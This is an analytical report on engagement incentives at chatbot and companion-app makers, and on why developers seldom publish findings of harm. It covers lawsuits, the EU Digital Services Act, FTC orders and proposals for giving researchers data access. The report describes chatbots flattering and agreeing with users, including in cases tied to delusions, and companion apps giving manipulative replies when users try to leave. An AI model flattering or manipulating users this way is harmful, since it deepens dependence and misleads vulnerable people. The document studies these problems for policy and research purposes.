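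The clearest report of a company measuring how long people use its chatbot concerns xAI, which makes Grok. According to The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Musk promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. The company also released sexualised companions to become more popular and ignored internal warnings. The Independent reports that the story drew on leaked documents and at least seven anonymous former employees, though the account of the metric came from two people.

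#### How selection can produce a clingy chatbot

A company can end up with a clingy chatbot even if nobody there wants one. Suppose engineers compare five versions that vary in usefulness and clinginess. The two traits are unrelated, and both increase return visits by the same amount. If the company picks the version with the most return visits, that version will on average be 0.8 standard deviations above a typical candidate in both usefulness and clinginess.

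If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner, five updates will raise both traits by about four standard deviations. The company could truthfully say that every update made the chatbot more useful.

This possibility weakens one argument in the lawsuits against OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026. They treat ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users and build dependency, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they do not amount to eight separate investigations.

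### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company's goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The denial is therefore compatible with what employees told reporters, because a company can disregard time spent and still favour whatever brings people back every day.

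Some of OpenAI's decisions support its statement. It released the less flattering GPT-5 and later reduced the teasers. In October 2025 it also added a section to its rules for model behaviour that discourages language likely to foster emotional reliance. But it released HH over the objections of its staff.

Outsiders could test the denial properly if they had:

- the figures for return visits, session length, user ratings and well-being for every candidate version, including those that OpenAI rejected;
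- the reward signals used in training, and the weight of each;
- the results of experiments that removed follow-up offers or changed the break reminders;
- the share of people who took a break after a reminder.

The most revealing decisions would be those where the measures disagreed. OpenAI's statement would be convincing if the company had repeatedly turned down versions that increased return visits because they seemed bad for users, and hard to believe if it had never done so.

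### Telling value from compulsion

People also return to things that help them. A student who opens ChatGPT every day before an exam may be learning a lot. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) found in real chat logs that users tended to write longer replies and ask more exploratory questions after a chatbot asked a curious question than after it asked another kind. The link may not be causal, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't count every follow-up question as an attempt to keep people talking.

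Loyalty to a product is equally ambiguous. OpenAI triggered the largest user backlash in its history when it cut off access to GPT-4o in August 2025, according to Platformer. Before the model's final retirement in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. Some may have found it more helpful than its successors and others may have been unable to give it up, but both groups would have protested.

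To tell them apart, researchers need to ask about more than use:

| Measure | If the chatbot is valuable | If use is compulsive |
|---|---|---|
| Regret soon after a session | The time felt well spent | The user wishes they had stopped earlier |
| Planned and actual length | Roughly the same | Sessions often run over |
| Attempts to cut back | Rare or successful | Repeated and unsuccessful |
| What use displaces | Web searches or television | Sleep, work or friends |
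| Reaction when hooks disappear | The user misses them | The user spends less time and is content |

Outside researchers could test the effect of teasers and closing offers without a developer's help. They could write a browser extension that deletes both from ChatGPT's replies, then turn it on for a random half of volunteers. If those volunteers spent less time chatting than the rest but finished just as many tasks and felt less regret, the teasers and offers had probably been wasting people's time. If they finished fewer tasks, some of the offers had been useful.

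Measures of regret can miss harm, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great discovery may regret nothing. Researchers would also have to ask about sleep, money and relationships, and preferably get a relative's account.

Longer use is not in itself a harm. In the UK trial that varied a chatbot's warmth, warmer versions increased attachment but made no detectable difference to average emotional health after a month. Moore and colleagues found that romantic messages precede much longer conversations, but that finding does not show whether the extra time hurt anyone.

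### How pricing changes the incentive

With a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat brings in no money and adds to the company's computing bill. The company gains when people renew, and OpenAI argues that this aligns its goals with its users'. But people may renew because they are dependent or because cancelling is difficult. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five companion apps they studied did not explain clearly how to unsubscribe.

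Most ChatGPT users also pay nothing. In April, Fortune (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about 94% were using it free. A free user who forms a daily habit is more likely to subscribe, so the company has reason to encourage return visits even if it doesn't care how much time people spend chatting.

OpenAI introduced advertising after it published its statement, so the time free users spend chatting can now earn it money directly. The incentive to prolong that time still looks fairly weak. Annualised advertising revenue of $1 billion, spread over about 850 million free users, is roughly $1.20 per user per year, so one subscriber paying $5 a month would bring in the same revenue as 50 free users. The incentive will grow stronger if advertising revenue grows faster than the number of users.

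Companion apps can make money from the relationship more directly. All five apps in Rauh and colleagues' audit sell in-app currency, which users can spend on items for their character or on more generated content. HiWaifu shows a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opens a chat, so it can earn money each time the user returns.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety or suicidal tendencies. An app that sells intimacy can earn more from stronger attachment even if users spend no more time on it. The US Federal Trade Commission has asked companies that offer companion chatbots how they make money from engagement.

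The farewell study offers only a rough test of whether pricing affects manipulation, because it compared just six apps that also differ in other ways. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertisements and gave manipulative replies most often, but Chai also carried advertisements and gave such replies least often of the five commercial apps. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium add-ons, gave none. Researchers could learn more by repeating the farewell test on the same app before and after it introduces advertising or starts charging for intimacy.

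## Why developers rarely publish findings of harm

A company that earns more when users grow attached to its chatbot has a motive to keep quiet about harm, but that doesn't show it has anything to hide. When a developer has published nothing about a harm, outsiders usually can't tell whether it never looked, looked and found nothing, or found something and kept it private.

### How little developers have published

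*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six US universities and five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural topics such as sycophancy, persuasion or addictive design. None dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots.

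The low company figure is poor evidence of concealment, because the figure for universities was similarly low. After dividing credit for jointly written papers, Strauss and colleagues counted 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers, and behavioural topics made up about 0.4% of each group. They also missed some relevant work, because they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "sycophancy" and "addictive" but not "loneliness" or "companion", and they left out system cards, in which developers describe a new model's safety tests. Their search ended just as research on chatbots and mental health was starting to grow quickly.

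AI safety researchers seldom study users. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, of which about 1% studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Almost three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. Delaney (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine technical approaches, but did not cover research on users' well-being. Developers probably publish few findings of harm partly out of habit, since people trained to study models may not think of surveying users.

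The main exceptions are OpenAI's weekly percentages, its joint work with the MIT Media Lab, and Anthropic's studies of Claude. None of these covers a companion app, where attachment is much of what the customer pays for. Georgetown Law (2025) points out that OpenAI did not commit to updating its percentages regularly.

### Legal exposure

OpenAI faces around 80 injury and state lawsuits in the United States, according to a rough, unofficial count in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. The blog's list includes a Pennsylvania complaint that appears to concern Character.AI, which has faced similar suits.

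A plaintiff who claims that a company failed to warn users generally has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to sell a dangerous product while lying about it. Those cases may therefore depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to adequately disclose known risks.

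Suppose a developer's study shows in March that a memory feature makes delusions worse, and the developer changes nothing until June. Anyone who fell ill in between can argue that the developer knew and gave no warning. Without the study, that person would have to argue that the developer should have known, which is usually harder.

Lawyers have used several kinds of evidence to argue that OpenAI knew:

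- **Its own published statements.** In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff's lawyers quote OpenAI's post-mortem on sycophancy as something the company "later admitted".
- **Warnings from staff.** The same lawyers quote OpenAI safety researchers who warned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most plaintiffs in a group of about a dozen cases allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.
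- **Research that OpenAI helped to carry out.** In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state cites the MIT and OpenAI trial as evidence that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier.
- **A former employee's analysis.** Florida also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who read the chat logs of Allan Brooks and found that ChatGPT had agreed with him in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

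Some complaints allege more than this evidence shows. Tech Justice Law (2025) alleged on behalf of a user named Jacob Irwin that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT "knowing the product would cause some users to suffer depression and psychosis", and used the same words in its complaint for Brooks. A warning that a model flatters people does not show that OpenAI knew it would make some of them psychotic, and no court has yet decided what OpenAI knew.

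The complaints also cite careful publications without their caveats. OpenAI's post-mortem described one update, which the company withdrew within days, but the Lines complaint quotes a sentence from the post-mortem as a description of GPT-4o without mentioning the update. Florida cites the one part of the MIT trial that did not come from random assignment, and omits that the assigned voices and topics made little difference to loneliness. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that opponents will treat any unfavourable finding the same way. That is a plausible reason not to publish, but nobody has produced a record of OpenAI withholding a study on legal advice.

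Withholding findings also gives a company little legal protection, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. A jury may judge a company more harshly for hiding a finding than for publishing it with a warning. In New Mexico, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta after the state argued that the company had called its platforms safe for children while knowing they were not. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief.

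Good data could help a developer in court. OpenAI is likely to argue that users who came to harm were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. The best support for that argument would be a study showing that similar people who did not use ChatGPT became ill just as often. But running the study would be risky for OpenAI, because the result might support the plaintiffs instead.

### Commercial cost

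A developer may also withhold a finding because it could implicate a feature that helps sell the product, such as sycophancy, which many users prefer. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have economic reasons not to research or publicise findings that might slow the adoption of their products. They infer this from the companies' interests and the subjects of their papers, not from internal records. OpenAI's incentive to withhold such findings may have grown as it prepared to sell shares to the public. PBS News mentions those preparations in its report on a multistate investigation of the company.

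Developers often release bad news together with a fix. OpenAI published its weekly percentages when it announced that ChatGPT handled such conversations better. Anthropic reported how often Claude was sycophantic about relationships alongside a new model that it said was half as sycophantic. If this practice is common, outsiders will mostly hear about problems that a company has already reduced, and last about those it can't or doesn't want to solve.

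Developers do sometimes publish findings of harm. Anthropic's researchers and outside colleagues reported that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common during 2025 and that users tended to like them. The researchers had no remedy to promote alongside these findings. Publishing may still benefit Anthropic commercially by giving it a reputation for candour, though an app that sells romance would probably benefit less.

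### Privacy

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, so developers have good reason not to release users' conversations. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold aggregate figures, because nobody can identify a user from the statement that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week.

Totals can reveal something about individuals if the groups are very small, such as users of one age in one town. A developer can leave out those groups or use differential privacy, which adds a small random error to every count. Under a strict setting, the error might typically be about ten people. That would hide whether any one person was in the data but would hardly affect a count of 560,000.

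Privacy restricts what a developer can study. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's team had to analyse single conversations and could not follow a person's beliefs over months. Users might also object to software that searches private messages for signs of illness, but OpenAI already runs such software, and publishing the total would not intrude further on the people it has flagged.

### Weak measurement

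The numbers may be unreliable. A detector for rare harms can flag many more healthy people than ill ones, and the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed. A rate of "bad replies" also depends on a disputed standard. Platformer reports little agreement on what a chatbot should do when someone mentions suicide or expresses a delusion, since a person in crisis can easily ignore a helpline number.

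A developer could reasonably worry about headlines based on a number it barely trusts, because readers do misuse such figures. The Vanderbilt researchers did so when they wrote that their own rate converged with OpenAI's.

Developers should publish the uncertainty in their measurements too. OpenAI could have published its classifier's error rates without exposing any user. It already lists measuring risks, partly with data from real conversations, as a step in improving ChatGPT's replies. Measurements good enough to guide changes to a product with a billion users should be good enough to publish with a margin of error.

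### Looking worse than silent rivals

Publishing can also make a company look worse than competitors that don't measure harm or don't publish what they find. Among companies that do publish, those that detect more of the harm may look worse. Suppose that 0.07% of users at each of two companies show signs of psychosis in a given week. One company's detector finds 90% of them and the other's finds 40%, and neither flags anyone wrongly. The first company would report 0.063% and the second 0.028%, so the company with the better detector would seem more than twice as dangerous.

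Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained in a 2021 email that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", according to AppleInsider. The email became public in the New Mexico case. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta's Social-Issue Research* reports that he also wrote that recent events had led him to consider changing Meta's approach to research on social issues. Staff discussed centralising sensitive studies to restrict access to them, outsourcing the work or disbanding some teams, and favoured centralising. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

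This is the best direct evidence for any of the explanations, because it records an executive's reasoning at the time. But it comes from a social media company, and chatbot developers may reason differently. Requiring every developer to report the same measure, checked in the same way, would remove much of the disadvantage of publishing.

### What Meta did with its research

In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025). US school districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work instead of publishing. Horwitz (2025) reported in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* that Meta had opposed unsealing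 the documents.

Meta says the study's methods were flawed, and staff had attributed the results to a "media narrative" about the company, HackerNoon reports. At least one researcher on the project disagreed, and internal discussions compared Meta's conduct to the tobacco industry's, according to TechSpot. The objection to the methods is reasonable, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and may expect to feel better. The trial that paid people to give up ChatGPT has the same weakness. But flawed methods are a reason to run a better study, and the plaintiffs allege that Meta stopped the research instead.

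Keeping research private did not protect Meta for long. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal used documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen to report that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers. State attorneys general investigated and then sued. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That was about a month of its 2025 revenue. The week before the settlement, former engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that Meta put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products.

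These events make it more believable that a chatbot developer would bury a study, but they don't show that one has. The evidence about the two industries differs:

| | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped a study after unfavourable results | Plaintiffs allege it, quoting internal documents | No comparable internal record is public |
| Ignored staff concerns about a product | Béjar testified to this | Staff told reporters that it released a sycophantic update despite a warning |
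| Hid safety warnings from the public | States alleged it; Meta settled | Florida alleges it |

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI had "suppressed internal safety warnings", according to PBS News. But a staff warning is not a completed study, and the public case against OpenAI has so far relied mostly on such warnings, chat logs and the company's own statements. The Meta record is also limited, because plaintiffs chose which documents to quote and the settlement ended the federal trial before a jury could decide whether the company had hidden harm.

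Meta mostly shows people what other people have posted, whereas a chatbot's developer supplies every reply. A study that found harmful replies would implicate the developer more directly than a study of Instagram implicated Meta, so a chatbot developer may have even more reason to keep such a study private.

#### Adler's call for regular reports

Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, wants the company to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on other safety data.

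Repeated measurements would be far more useful than OpenAI's single set of percentages. If the company had published quarterly figures through 2025 using the same classifier, outsiders could have seen whether signs of distress rose while GPT-4o was the default model and fell after GPT-5 replaced it. They could not have concluded that the model caused the change, but they would have known which periods to examine more closely.

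Regular reports would not stop a company from withholding its worst findings. Meta, one of Adler's own examples, published safety reports for years, but the public learned about Project Mercury from a lawsuit. A company that decides what to report can choose measures on which it does well. Adler's experience makes him a knowledgeable critic, but his proposal is not evidence that OpenAI has an unpublished study of harm.

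### How developers shape outside research

Developers also influence what outsiders study. OpenAI has offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for research on AI and mental health. A critique published by UC Riverside (2025) compares this with the 2024 median of $642,918 for research project grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health. The critics object more strongly that OpenAI is withholding the data that would help researchers most, its records of how people use ChatGPT.

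Small grants encourage researchers to choose questions they can answer cheaply. A few thousand dollars may cover a test with simulated users. But OpenAI's largest grant would pay for only about 14,000 of the roughly 22,000 donated chat histories needed to measure a rare harm such as possible psychosis or mania, with nothing left for staff. OpenAI may have intended only to support early work, but the grants still influence which questions researchers choose.

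Credits for using a developer's models have a similar effect. Researchers can spend them on testing those models or labelling text, but not on interviewing patients. A team with plenty of credits and little cash will probably study chatbots' output more than its effects on users.

In a joint study, the company may also help choose the comparison. The MIT and OpenAI trial compared voices and topics, which a developer can easily change, but included no group that went without a chatbot. The academics might have made the same choice on their own, so the design does not prove that OpenAI steered them. The team also published results unflattering to ChatGPT.

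Meta's partnership with 17 outside researchers on the 2020 US election shows that a company can shape research without controlling the results. Meta's staff helped design the studies, but the company could not restrict the findings, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. But he told Tech Policy Press that it was "independence by permission" and not a model for future collaborations.

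Meta still had a large influence on what the public heard. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, had concluded more narrowly that some proposed fixes might be less promising than people had hoped. Just Security argues that Clegg went much further than the findings allowed. Meta could also decide whether there would be another study. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to the company that it was not repeating the project for the 2024 election and had ended access to an important research tool.

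Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require the company's approval before publication, though they don't count how many do.

### Whether disclosure rules would discourage research

A law that made developers publish every harm they found could give them a reason to stop looking. Plaintiffs could use the published evidence, and a company could avoid that risk by not studying its users, since it could then truthfully say it had nothing to report.

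Zuckerberg's email gives this worry some support, because he considered changing Meta's research when it was causing the company trouble. But the trouble came from publicity, not a disclosure law, and Meta's staff favoured restricting who could see sensitive studies rather than ending them. Developers also need to measure harm to fix it. And ignorance doesn't always protect a company legally, because a court can hold it responsible for a danger it should have discovered.

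A law could avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to measure harms as well as publish the results. If every large developer had to run the same test on the same schedule, none could gain by not measuring. Developers might still avoid research beyond the required test, so the choice of test would matter a great deal.

Companies might report more if the law protected those that report honestly. Strauss and colleagues point to US banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. The law protects banks from civil suits over reports made in good faith and penalises them for failing to report. Those reports are confidential, however, so copying the system exactly would inform regulators but not outside researchers. The protection would also have to be limited to the act of reporting. Otherwise a developer could report that a feature was making users ill, keep selling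 it and escape liability for the harm.

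## Getting access to the data that developers hold

A regulator or a court can make a developer hand over records it would not publish voluntarily, but few of those records reach researchers. The main exception is the European Union, where researchers can apply for a very large service's private data themselves. In the United States, they usually have to wait until a federal agency, a state or a lawsuit makes the records public.

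### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

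OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Some press reports give other dates. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November, which can't be right because the law allows four months from the day the company receives notice.

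From then on, OpenAI must assess every year whether ChatGPT endangers users' mental well-being, among other risks. It must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). OpenAI must also submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data.

The DSA is much less useful for studying companion apps. Character.AI has roughly 20 million monthly users worldwide, so it would be below the threshold even if all of them lived in the EU.

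#### Data that anyone can see

Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a designated company directly for data that is public on its service. They don't have to work at a university, so researchers at charities can apply, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. In a case against X, a Berlin court ruled that researchers can sue for this access in the country where they are based, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X’s Data*.

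The right in Article 40(12) is useful for studying social media, where many posts are public. Conversations with ChatGPT are private unless a user shares them, so the right offers little to someone studying delusions or emotional dependence.

#### Applying for private data

Article 40(4) covers data that the public cannot see. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure, which for ChatGPT would work like this:

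1. **Show that the team qualifies.** The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also justify the data they want, connect the project to a risk that the DSA covers and promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. **Apply through the EU's portal.** The team can apply to the regulator in its own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. OpenAI's is in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the decision either way.
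3. **Wait for the decision.** The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the form of access.
4. **Deal with objections.** The company can ask the regulator to amend the request, for example because the data do not exist, and can propose mediation. Commercial sensitivity may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. The law firm Matheson adds that a company may also challenge the whole request under Irish law.
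5. **Analyse the data.** The team either receives a copy or works inside a secure computing environment. The regulator can end the access if the team no longer meets the conditions.

A team that applied on 1 February 2027 could expect a decision around the end of May. If OpenAI then refused to comply, the Commission could investigate and fine it up to 6% of its global revenue. But such investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), so a ruling might not come until 2029. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the model in question several times.

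Designated companies should also publish catalogues of the data they hold. Researchers can ask for data that a catalogue leaves out, and OpenAI's publications would help them do so. For example, OpenAI has published a weekly percentage from a classifier for signs of psychosis, so it would be hard for it to deny having that classifier.

#### What happened to the first applicants

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. A day later, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications that the regulator received by the end of 2025.

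*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta, Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the first possible day. In February the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven conditions. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full-time at two universities, because their documents were not in one of its official languages. It also rejected their security plans, which followed standards that research funders had accepted.

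They conclude that an application is a legal procedure and that a university should prepare it with its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. An application for ChatGPT conversations would probably face even closer scrutiny, since people tell chatbots things they would not post on TikTok. The regulator also found that Goanta and Iamnitchi had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests. That should concern teams that have accepted model credits or gifts from OpenAI, as the Stanford-led team did.

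A request for data may be more likely to succeed if it addresses a narrow question. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research organisation, applied for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop at the AI-generated summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this work. If so, it must have been among the first organisations to get such access.

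### Whether the EU rules reach private conversations

The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, but most of the reported harms arose in ordinary conversation. OpenAI can argue that those conversations fall outside the designation. According to PYMNTS, the company has confirmed that its published EU user figures count only people who use ChatGPT for search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports Politico's interpretation that the rules should cover a request for the names of local election candidates, but perhaps not a discussion of whom to vote for.

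OpenAI could also cite the case of WhatsApp. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, its public broadcasting feature. Reuters reported that the decision did not affect private messaging.

There are also good arguments for reading the law more broadly. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and said it would gain powers to investigate "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the DSA also requires companies to assess risks from related systems, and argue that the chat function could be such a system. Vetted researchers may request data to study those same risks, so a broad reading would help them as well as the Commission. Lorente and Gardhouse go further in *Between search and platform* (2026), arguing that the law should treat ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform.

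The comparison with WhatsApp looks weak. Private messages on WhatsApp come from other people and are separate from Channels, whereas ChatGPT searches and converses in the same window. A man might ask it for news about a surveillance programme and then ask whether the programme is watching him. Covering the first answer but not the second would be artificial, especially since the DSA lists harm to mental well-being as a risk. The Irish regulator might still take the narrower view, and OpenAI could challenge an unfavourable decision.

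Researchers could divide an application for data into two parts, one for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web and one for all the others. If the regulator rejected the second part, they would still have the first. However, the search conversations would be a poor sample for studying attachment, because someone who wants comfort or a romantic role-play gives ChatGPT little reason to search.

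The DSA also doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platform companies interpret the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of aggregated and anonymised figures. A company might therefore offer a spreadsheet of totals to a researcher who asked for conversations. The totals would show how many users the company's own classifier flagged, but the researcher couldn't use them to check whether the classifier was right.

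### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders asked how each company:

- makes money from engagement;
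- develops and approves characters;
- measures, tests and monitors for harm before and after release;
- limits harm to children and informs users and parents of the risks;
- uses or shares personal information from conversations.

Answers to the third question would be especially valuable because they could show whether a company had looked for a harm and what it found. But the companies give their answers to the FTC, not to researchers.

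The FTC used its section 6(b) power, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can publish a report afterward, excluding trade secrets, but has no deadline. Its study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029.

The FTC's more recent demands are part of an investigation. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

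Investigators can get more material than researchers can, including emails and sworn answers. But they look for evidence of a violation, which may not include the figures needed to calculate a rate of harm. The public will probably see little of the material unless the FTC brings a case or announces a settlement. Researchers could suggest questions to the agency, such as what error rates each company has measured for its crisis detector.

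### State reporting laws

California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, was the first state law to require operators of companion chatbots to report figures regularly. From 1 July 2027, they must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must publish data from these reports on its website, and the reports must not contain personal information about users.

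The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. This definition could cover ChatGPT as well as Replika, although a developer might dispute that.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because it depends on several things at once:

referrals = users × crisis disclosures per user × share of disclosures that lead to a referral

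An app that responds reliably to crisis disclosures will have more referrals to report than a similar app that misses most of them, so it may look more dangerous. A fall in referrals from one year to the next could mean fewer crises, fewer users or a worse detector.

California could fix much of this by also requiring operators to report their number of users and how each detector performs on a standard test. Even then, the figures would cover only suicide and self-harm, not how often a chatbot endorsed a delusion or how many users had tried and failed to cut back. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a crisis procedure and to remind users that they are not talking to a human, but it does not require a comparable annual count.

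### Evidence from lawsuits

Lawsuits have uncovered revealing documents about technology companies, such as those on Meta's Project Mercury. They can also force a developer to hand over far more conversations than any data donation has collected. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a judge upheld the order in January 2026 over OpenAI's privacy objections.

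A sample that large would include many examples of rare events. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. At that rate, the 20 million conversations would contain at least 2,000 such messages, even if each conversation had only one user message. But the publishers wanted the conversations as evidence of copying. Court orders restrict who can see such material and what they may use it for, so a psychiatrist could not get a copy just by asking.

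Injury cases involve more relevant questions but usually centre on the logs of the person who was harmed. A plaintiff's lawyers can also request the company's records of experiments, complaints and safety flags, which their expert witnesses may be able to analyse. The experts generally cannot publish their findings unless the court unseals them. If the case settles first, the evidence may stay sealed.

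Researchers, journalists and advocacy groups can ask a court to unseal documents. Courts are more likely to release tables of totals than users' conversations. States that settle with a developer could also require research access as part of the settlement, which would help more people than a promise to improve safety that outsiders cannot check.

### Voluntary access and protection for testers

Voluntary programmes are the quickest route when a company is willing, but the company can change its mind. Goanta and Iamnitchi mention X's high fees for access to its data, Meta's closure of the research tool CrowdTangle and a TikTok research interface that returned incomplete results. OpenAI's grants for mental health research provide money but no right to see its usage records. In a better programme, the company would commit to several years of access, let an independent panel choose the projects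 and give up any right to block publication.

Researchers who test a chatbot from outside by simulating hundreds of suicidal or delusional users may break the company's terms of use, and the company can close their account in the middle of a study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as protecting any personal data they come across.

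A safe harbour would especially help studies of the public apps, which can behave very differently from the developer interface. It would also protect critics whom a company might otherwise shut out. But it would only make it safer to collect a chatbot's replies to invented users, without giving researchers access to the records of real users.

### A repository of adverse events

Another proposal is to collect anonymised reports of serious harm in one place, as medicine and aviation already do. NASA runs such a system for US aviation. Pilots and other staff report errors in confidence, NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

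A repository of chatbot harms could take reports from users, relatives, clinicians and developers. Each report would need to state the product and model version, the dates of use, what happened, whether a clinician had examined the person and whether a transcript exists. The Human Line Project's form already collects some of this, but a public health body running a repository would have less stake in the results and could reach people who have never heard of a support group.

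The repository would mainly serve as an early warning. If reports about one chatbot rose from 10 a week to 40 just after an update, researchers would know which version to examine. A newspaper story could also cause such an increase, so they would have to check whether reports about other chatbots had risen too.

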